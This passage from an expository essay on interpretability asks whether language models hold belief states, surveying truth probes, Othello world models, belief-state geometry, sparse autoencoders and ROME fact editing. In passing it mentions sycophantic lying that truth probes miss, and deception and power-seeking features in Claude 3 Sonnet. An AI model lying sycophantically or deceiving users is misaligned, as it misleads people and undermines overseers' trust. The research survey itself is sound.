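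The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". If the probe's two numbers add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better, but they suggested that conjunctions could show which labelling is right. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, which reversed labels would mark as true.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Across the five models that had not already been trained on most of the datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When they began UnifiedQA's prompts with questions that had wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's went from 82.1%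 to 83.8%. This suggested that the model's activations contained better answers than it gave. However, the results were much the same when the opening questions had right answers, so the drop may only reflect an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple statements and their negations. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers choose the better of two labellings. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it. Such a probe labels "The earth is flat" true and "The earth is not flat" false, and doing so lowers its loss. Subtracting the averages failed to hide the word "not" as intended. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left after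 the subtraction, which may not be true.

The loss also pushes every answer towards 0 or 1. A pair at 0.6 and 0.4 is consistent but has a loss of 0.16, however well those numbers fit the model's real uncertainty. So even where the method works, it can recover only all-or-nothing beliefs, not the kind of probability distribution Lewis had in mind.

### One direction or two?

Marks and Tegmark built cleaner datasets of simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with negations and conjunctions of some of them, and ran these through three sizes of LLaMA-2. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on data where the true statements were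 the unlikely ones, so the truth probes were picking up on more than how likely the text was.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether shifting a model's activations along a truth direction changed its answers. Each prompt ended with a statement about a Spanish word followed by "This statement is:", and the model had to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE". When they shifted the activations for false statements, a score of 0 meant no effect and 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. Their best direction for the 13-billion-parameter model was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, calculated from statements about cities and their negations. It scored 0.85, and 0.97 when they shifted true statements the other way. A standard linear probe trained on the same data classified statements about as well but scored only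 0.33 and 0.52, so a probe's accuracy does not show which direction the model uses. It remains unexplained why a direction taken from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, despite being a poor guide to truth.

Negation caused difficulty here too. At one layer of the same model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for their negations. Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. A general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". A second direction, which depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), also separates them, but the sides switch for negated statements.

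A small calculation shows why this would make a probe unreliable. Let true statements lie at *a* on the general direction and false ones at −*a*. On the polarity direction, let true affirmative statements lie at *b* and false ones at −*b*, with the signs reversed for negations. A probe trained on affirmative statements by subtracting the false average from the true average will point towards (*a*, *b*). It scores a true affirmative statement at *a*² + *b*² and a true negated one at *a*² − *b*². If *b* is smaller than *a*, the probe also works on negations. If they are equal, it gives true and false negations the same score, and if *b* is larger, it labels every negation incorrectly.

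Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities got the negations almost perfectly backwards, but in the middle layers they got them right. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions are a stage in the model's processing. This cannot fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the last layers of LLaMA 30b.

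### Where truth directions hold

Bao and colleagues argue that the remaining failures come from the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the six subjects in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model they tried. They used a lenient threshold, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. In Llama-3.1-8B the probes also exceeded that threshold on "and" and "or" statements, but did worse on "or" for three of the subjects.

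The probes also worked on questions and answers, though less well. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly. A probe classed 80.3% of its answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right. This is an improvement, but by these figures the probe also classed about 65% of the wrong answers as true.

Probes do worse on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" carried over well to negations and conjunctions but not to counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the two-city version of the counting task scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so the information was partly available, but along a different direction. For sums with three operations, true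 and false statements were mixed together in the activations, possibly because the models had not worked out the sums by the end of the sentence. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and none of the models they tested had more than about nine billion parameters.

Probe results also depend on wording. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. But with such instructions in place, a probe trained on one-step sums classified simple facts almost perfectly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that in medical question answering, negation and a change in the source of the text cause failures, while a change of register (how formal or casual the wording is) leaves the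 truth direction largely intact.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B carried over well among five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on examples of all the types, including sycophantic lying, did well on each, so the model does have a direction that works broadly. But finding it required examples of sycophantic lying, and researchers cannot collect examples of a kind of lie they have not thought of.

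Keeping track of truth could plausibly help a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. This explanation fits simple facts better than three-step sums, and the evidence from real models follows the same pattern. In capable models, truth directions for simple facts usually survive negation, conjunction and a change of subject. They are unreliable when a statement takes several steps to check, when the prompt changes, or when the model has a reason to say something false.

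### Four standards for a belief

Even a reliable probe might be detecting something other than beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes. A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets four standards for counting an internal representation as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

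*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answers. They include this standard because, in their view, attributing beliefs to a model is worthwhile only if true beliefs help explain its success. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which is closer to Lewis's view, but judged that too hard to test. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any usable set of statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed.

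*Coherence* requires the verdicts to be roughly consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if they are graded, and to extend to combinations of statements. Rephrasing a statement should not change its verdict, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one. This amounts to requiring coarse-grained content, at least where the equivalence is easy to see.

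*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the representation to work across subjects. A representation would fail this requirement if truth lay along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently in each subject, but researchers could not then read its beliefs on a new subject.

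*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. In their example, a researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and checks whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence of use, but only in the narrow task of labelling statements true or false. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on whether models of this type have beliefs.

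### Two right out of three

Coherence is the holistic standard because it concerns how a model's verdicts relate to one another. A researcher can check whether one verdict is accurate without looking at any others, but a single verdict on an ordinary statement cannot be coherent or incoherent. Herrmann and Levinstein's example uses three true statements: "Paris is in France", "Proust was a French author", and the two joined with "and". A probe that labels each statement true or false can produce eight sets of verdicts.

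| Paris | Proust | Both | Number right | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 3 | yes |
| true | true | false | 2 | no |
| true | false | true | 2 | no |
| false | true | true | 2 | no |
| true | false | false | 1 | yes |
| false | true | false | 1 | yes |
| false | false | true | 1 | no |
| false | false | false | 0 | yes |

Suppose that a probe labels the Paris and Proust statements correctly but labels the joint statement false. Two of its three labels are right, but there is no possible world in which all three are correct. The same is true of every set with exactly two right labels. If none are right, the labels are consistent, though they describe a possible world other than the actual one. If only one is right, the labels may or may not be consistent.

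Larger tests have the same problem. Suppose a probe is tested on a hundred such trios, with every statement true, and gets 90% right on each of the three kinds of statement. With that accuracy, it could be inconsistent on thirty trios, if each of its thirty errors falls in a different trio. It could also be consistent on all hundred, if the errors all fall in the same ten trios, because it would then reject all three statements in each of those ten.

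A perfect score guarantees consistent verdicts on the statements tested, since true statements cannot contradict one another, but the probe's probabilities can still be incoherent. A probe that gives 0.8 to the statement about Paris, 0.7 to the one about Proust and 0.75 to their conjunction classifies all three correctly, because each number is above 0.5. But a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts, so no probability distribution over possible worlds matches these numbers.

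Published tests on conjunctions mostly do not check whether a probe's verdict on a conjunction fits its verdicts on the parts. Bao and colleagues, for example, measured how well their probes ranked true conjunctions above false ones. If the verdicts did clash, either the probe or the model could be at fault. Consistent verdicts would not show that the probe tracks belief, since the probe that labelled sentences by the presence of "not" was nearly perfectly consistent across each pair. Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence because it lets an interpreter treat the model as seeing the world in roughly one way. If the verdicts clash badly, the model may have no single belief state for them to describe.

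### What a secure truth direction would provide

If researchers found a direction that met all four standards, they would no longer need a new probe for every proposition. In the museum and trains example, a researcher who got 0.5 for each proposition could feed the model "The museum is open and the trains are running" and read off *x*, the missing number.

Coherence would make each verdict more informative, because some verdicts would determine others. But the number of possible worlds doubles with each yes/no fact, so a complete picture of fifty facts could still take more than a thousand trillion verdicts, unless the researcher already knew something about how the facts depended on one another.

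Burns and colleagues note that their method works only if the model actively evaluates the statement it is given. The probe's output could therefore reflect a judgement the model forms when it reads the statement, rather than a belief it already held.

A probe also gives verdicts only on sentences that a researcher supplies. Each verdict constrains the belief state, but the probe does not list what the model believes, and it cannot show which distinctions the researcher has failed to ask about.

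## Can interpretability recover a whole picture of the world?

Some probes are designed to decode a whole state of affairs rather than classify one sentence at a time. The target might be the position on a game board, the layout of a country, or the probability of each state a hidden process might be in. If such a probe works, researchers can use it to answer many questions at once, including some that nobody thought to put into a sentence.

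### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black for one and white for the other, on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as "C5", so the vocabulary had 60 words, one for every square except the four central ones, which are filled before play begins. The data contained no description of the board or the colours of the discs.

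After training, the move that the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, so the researchers looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of units, which can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot, got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer.

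The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes then reached about 99.5% accuracy in the later layers, compared with about 75% with the colour labels.

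A simplified case shows why the labels matter. Suppose the network gives a square a score of +1 if it holds a disc of the player to move, and −1 if it holds an opponent's disc. A black disc scores +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so its average score is zero, and so is a white disc's. No weighted sum of that score can separate black from white on every turn. A more flexible probe can do it by reversing the score on alternate turns. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can easily project their own preconceptions onto a network. The rules treat the two players alike, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent, even though black and white seem the natural categories to someone watching a game.

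A low error rate per square can still leave many boards slightly wrong. At 1.7%, there is about one wrong square per board, and if the errors fell at random, only a third of the boards would be entirely right. At 0.5%, nearly three-quarters would be. Real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make more boards entirely right than these estimates suggest.

These are still separate readings of 64 squares. Together they describe the whole board because the list of moves fully determines the position. The museum and the trains were harder because the system was unsure about both, and two separate "unsure" answers did not show how the facts were related. That difficulty does not arise in Othello for a network that has followed the game correctly.

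### Changing a disc

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They adjusted its activations, a little at a time, until the probe gave a different colour for one chosen square. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer.

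These results show more than a probe's accuracy does, because flipping one disc can make several moves legal and several others illegal, and the network's predictions changed accordingly. Similarly, moving the abbey on the walker's map changed nineteen distances. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, however, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, so they had to repeat the edit in every remaining layer.

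The network does not always depend on its representation of the board, either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and more often towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and an empty one is quite likely to be a legal move, so a simple rule about an empty square and its neighbours might be enough. Yet editing the representation still changed the predictions late in the game, reducing the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses more than one at once.

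So the network represents the board, and this representation affects its moves, but it does not explain everything the network does. Someone who knew only the represented board would predict most of the network's moves correctly, since most are legal, but would be wrong about how it arrived at some of them. This would matter in an unusual position, where a local rule and the board could lead to different moves.

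### Seven models compared with one another

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, objected that probes may pick up accidental correlations and do not show how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Trained on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when it had to produce two moves in a row.

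Their test compares the activations of two models and does not use a probe for the board. They gave both models the same games and looked for a linear map, roughly a rotation, that would line up one model's activations with the other's. They then measured how closely the activations pointed in the same direction. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97% across the pairs of models and types of game. They mention accuracies of up to 99% in the abstract, but the highest similarity score is 97.2%.

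The scores compare the models with one another, not with a board, so it is hard to agree with Yuan and Søgaard that the scores are stronger evidence for a world model than the probes provided. Two models that had each kept only a record of the moves would match as well. The compared versions had also trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, they chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so they are unlikely to have shared an accurate board. In the games Yuan and Søgaard illustrate, the square that a model represented as most similar to its chosen move was next to that move on the board, which is a more direct sign of a layout.

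The seven models are also weaker evidence about ordinary language models than their names suggest, because they were all trained specifically on Othello. Earlier training on text often made them worse at the game.

### When does a readout count as a world model?

Researchers can find some pattern in almost any large set of activations, so they need a standard for which patterns matter. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes one. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner uses a network to turn camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, converts its activations into a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. This definition covers the state of the world, and the paper leaves for later whether the network represents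 how actions change that state.

Interpretability researchers look inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues' study of street maps draws conclusions from models' behaviour. A program that played noughts and crosses by looking up every sequence of moves in a table would play perfectly, but interpretability researchers would not say it had a model of the game.

Three further conditions make the definition stricter. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could get the same description straight from the input. It is *emergent* if no such function could get it from the output, since a network whose task is to report a fact will contain that fact. It is *causal* if it affects some of what the network does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also relax the definition to allow for a *local* world model, which works only for certain kinds of input, and they suspect that general-purpose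 systems will have only local ones.

The Othello board meets most of these conditions. Which squares are occupied is not learned in their sense, because discs never leave the board and a weighted sum of the moves is enough to identify those squares. A weighted sum is not enough for the colours, which depend on which discs each move flipped. The network's task was to produce legal moves rather than to describe positions, and the edits show that its representation of the board affects the moves it produces. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that the network also relies on "a variety of brittle heuristics", so the board only partly explains what it does. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer, so a readable board does not require much computation.

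In each of these experiments, researchers chose what to look for. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs have just flipped, and that changing this representation changed its moves. A probe for the board would not have revealed this, and the network may represent other things about the game that no one has thought to test.

### Places and dates

Large language models are trained on text about real places, so it is natural to look for a map of the world inside them. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of places with their coordinates, and the titles of songs, films and books with their release dates. They gave the names and titles to Llama-2 models and found that linear probes could recover the coordinates and dates. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) reused their data, including 17,381 places in the mainland United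 States.

Although these results come from a general language model, they are weaker evidence of a learned world model than the Othello results. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work is needed to establish that the map is learned, because simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography. For example, the name of a town in Texas probably appears near "Houston" and "Dallas" more often than near "Boston". If a weighted sum of such counts can place the town, a probe that places it from the model's activations does not show that the model learned anything beyond those counts.

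Researchers also obtain the map differently from the Othello board. They read the whole board from the activations at one point in one game. For the map, they give the model a name such as "Lake of the Ozarks", read off one position, repeat this thousands of times, and then plot all the points together themselves. A gazetteer, which lists coordinates place by place, contains the same information as a map, but someone who can recite it may not be able to say which of two towns is nearer to a third. To find out whether the model has a map that relates places to one another, researchers would have to change one place's position in its activations and then ask the model about distances and routes.

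Modell's method lets the activations partly determine the probe's target. An ordinary linear probe tests how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the year itself. Modell's probe finds the functions of the year that a weighted sum can predict best, along with the directions in the activations that carry them. Together these trace a curve for dates and a bent sheet for places. Llama 2-7b represented some of these functions more precisely than the year or the coordinates. These functions roughly separated one decade from another and, for places, many American states from their neighbours. So the model also represents location in terms other than latitude and longitude. The importance of states also fits the suspicion about word counts, because people who write about a town often mention its state.

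To test whether the model uses the curve for dates, Modell took vectors that trace the curve and added them to the model's activations. This could make the model complete a sentence about a work's release date with a chosen year. Dates therefore pass the causal test in at least this narrow task, but Modell did not show the same for places.

### Who is the baker?

Maps and game boards have fixed places for everything, but much of what a text conveys is which people or objects have which properties. A list of active concepts does not show which ones belong together, so "Ana is a baker and Boris is a pilot" and "Ana is a pilot and Boris is a baker" give the same list. For five people who each have one of five different jobs, the same list would fit 120 possible pairings.

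Feng and colleagues' propositional probes, which Chalmers lists among existing work on propositional interpretability, identify which name goes with which attribute. They output a set of simple propositions, such as that Ana is a baker. This set is closer to a state of affairs than a list of concepts is, and researchers don't have to write out each proposition beforehand. However, researchers still choose the kinds of attribute, and a list of name-attribute pairs cannot represent the information that either Ana or Boris is the pilot.

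An earlier study by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a small, artificial setting. The model's activations contained information about the resulting state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this as their example of a local world model, because the study had tuned the model for that setting and there was no evidence that the representation did anything elsewhere.

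### Reading out a probability distribution

A board shows one way things could be, but an unsure believer considers several possible, and Lewis's version of a belief state gives each a probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for whole probability distributions of this kind in small transformers, the type of network most language models use.

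The training data came from hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and then stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can keep a running estimate of which state the process is in.

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits x with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, and otherwise emits y. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for A should expect x with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If x appears, the probability that the process was in A when it emitted x rises to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. The process may then change state, so the probability that it will be in A for the next token is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.

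Shai and colleagues combine the two steps in one equation:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting x and moving from one given state to another. The 1 stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the numerator is 0.375 for A and 0.175 for B, which sum to 0.55. The new probability of A is 0.375 / 0.55, which is again about 0.68.

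| Tokens seen so far | Probability of A for the next token | Probability that the next token is x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| x | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| x, x | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| y | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| x, y | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| y, x | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The order of the tokens matters because older evidence counts for less. There is always a chance that the process has just switched, so the probability of A never rises above about 0.85, however many times x appears in a row.

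To find these beliefs in a network, Shai and colleagues recorded its activations for every possible input sequence and calculated the correct belief for each. Then they used linear regression to find the map

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of activations, b is the belief, and the numbers in W and c are those that make the average squared error smallest. If a network happened to store ten times the probability of A, plus 3, in a single unit, the map would subtract 3 and divide by 10. It works equally well if the network spreads the quantity over many units, as long as some weighted sum recovers it.

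Their main test used a process with three hidden states, called Mess3. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. The correct beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Using the regression, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional activation space where the same fractal appeared. The match improved during training, and it held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the regression was not forcing the activations into the expected shape.

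A sceptic could still say that the network represented only the next-token probabilities it was trained to predict. In the table above, the last column is 0.3 plus half the middle column, so a network that stored only the chance of x would pass the test. Mess3 has the same weakness, since differences in its next-token predictions closely match differences in belief.

Beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones avoid this problem. Consider a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1). An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit is next and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the random digit was the 1 or the 0. For both observers, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the chance that the one after it is 0 is 100% for the first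 observer and 25% for the second. A network that represented only its prediction for the next digit would not distinguish the two cases.

Shai and colleagues tested a harder process of this sort, with 36 distinct belief states. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Distances between beliefs in the network's representation closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The regression needed the activations from all the layers together because no single layer contained the full pattern. The last layer doesn't have to keep distinctions that don't affect the next token.

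A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so it is not obvious that it had to represent beliefs about the whole future. By contrast, a network that reads one token at a time and keeps only a summary of the past must put everything it will need into that summary. Shai and colleagues had proposed that a transformer would represent these beliefs anyway, and the result supports their proposal. The linear form isn't inevitable, because someone has built by hand a transformer that solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly.

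This method comes closer than the others covered so far to reading out a whole belief state. In the museum and trains example, the hidden states would be the four possible worlds. A single map would give the probability of each, including the missing *x*, so nobody would have to think of asking about the museum and the trains together.

The target, however, comes from researchers who built the process and so know its hidden states exactly. Even then, the target is not unique, because infinitely many hidden Markov models produce the same stream of tokens. For instance, State A could be two states that behave identically, and no network could learn to tell them apart from tokens alone. Shai and colleagues therefore use the smallest model that produces the data. This makes the belief state coarse in a precise way, because it separates only possibilities that could eventually affect the tokens.

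It is less clear here than it was for Othello whether the networks use these representations. Networks that predicted better also represented the beliefs more accurately, but Shai and colleagues did not directly test whether the representations carry out the updating.

The largest gap is between these networks and real language models. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Twelve yes/no facts make 4,096 possible worlds, which is about the number of activations a mid-sized language model computes for each token in a layer. Shai and colleagues accept that for board games or ordinary language a network could represent the distribution only in compressed form, and they leave open what it would keep. One obvious way to compress the distribution would be to store a probability for each fact and treat the facts as independent. That takes twelve numbers instead of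 4,095, but it discards the information about how the facts are related, so *x* would be missing from the network as well as from the researcher's readings.

### Why a list of features is not a belief state

Sparse autoencoders avoid two of these difficulties, because they work on large models and do not need a target chosen in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied them to the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. An autoencoder of this kind converts the activations for a token into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises

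loss = (error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how heavily the training penalises a long or strong list of active features. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, although 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token. Some were quite abstract, such as one for transport infrastructure that responded to bridges, tunnels and railway lines.

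The autoencoder's loss favors short descriptions that reconstruct the activations, but those descriptions need not express the model's beliefs. In the two-state example, the probability of A can take many values between 0 and 1. An autoencoder might represent it with one feature that grows stronger as A becomes more probable, with two features for A and B, or with separate features for the most common values. Any of these could reconstruct the activations well. To recover 0.68 from the features, a researcher would have to know which ones to combine and how to scale them, which the regression learned from the correct answers.

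The features are also incomplete. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% may be missing. They covered one layer, while the 36 belief states in Shai and colleagues' harder test appeared only when all the layers were taken together.

An active feature for a subject does not show the model's attitude to that subject, either. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for seeking power, and changed the model's behaviour by amplifying them. But they caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

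Researchers also disagree about whether the features belong to the model at all. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features amount to a basic kind of understanding, but they also list cases where autoencoders split one feature into several, picked up statistical accidents, or found features that failed on new data. Researchers have proposed remedies for these faults, but they would still need a way to connect better features with belief states, since more than one explanation can fit the same activations. Shai and colleagues expect the connection to be complicated, because one belief state may involve many features and one feature may appear in many belief states. Researchers could at least work out and check the connection for the small processes that Shai and colleagues study, where the correct beliefs can be calculated.

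## When one fact is changed, does the rest of the model follow?

When researchers flipped one disc in an Othello network's representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the new position. Researchers have tried the same thing with language models, changing one fact, such as which city a landmark is in, and then asking the model about other things. If the model's beliefs form one picture of the world, everything that depends on the changed fact should change too, and the rest should stay as it was.

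Changing a belief is harder than adding one. Someone who is unsure where a tower is can learn that it is in Rome by ruling out the possible worlds where it is elsewhere. Someone certain that it is in Paris has already ruled out every world where it is in Rome. To change her mind, she has to readmit some of those worlds, and the sentence "the tower is in Rome" does not determine which ones.

### Tracing a fact

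Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the Space Needle's being in Seattle. Each layer of the model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module then processes each token separately. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one prompt:

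1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

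The effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means the activation carries much of the information needed for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the feed-forward modules. Their contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall memorised facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

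### Rewriting it

To test this proposal, they built an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats one matrix of weights, W, in one feed-forward module as a memory that converts keys into values. A key is a list of numbers that identifies a subject, and a value is a list that represents what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

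1. Find the key, k\*. The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and average the numbers that reach W at the last token.
2. Find the new value, v\*. They search for a list of numbers that would make the model answer "Paris" if the module produced it. The search penalises any change in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
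3. Change W so that it converts k\* into v\* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Λ is the correction, v\* − Wk\*, scaled so that the new matrix maps the key k\* exactly to v\*.

In a toy case, each key is two numbers, each value is one number, and C drops out of the formula. If W is (2, 5) and k\* is (1, 0), the memory returns 2. To make it return 7, the edit changes W to (7, 5). The key (0, 1) still returns 5, but the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with k\*, now returns 8.2 instead of 5.2. The edit therefore also changes what the memory returns for subjects with similar keys, even if the new fact has nothing to do with them.

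Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one on almost every edited prompt and on 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Other methods either carried over to fewer rewordings or changed more of the similar subjects. One form of fine-tuning, which retrains weights on the new fact, carried over to only 48.7% of rewordings. A less constrained form carried over to 87.9%, but the right answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

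ROME's success with rewordings is weaker than its 96.4% score makes it look, because the score counts even a narrow lead for the new answer. The new answer led the old one by an average of 62.7 percentage points on rewordings, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompts.

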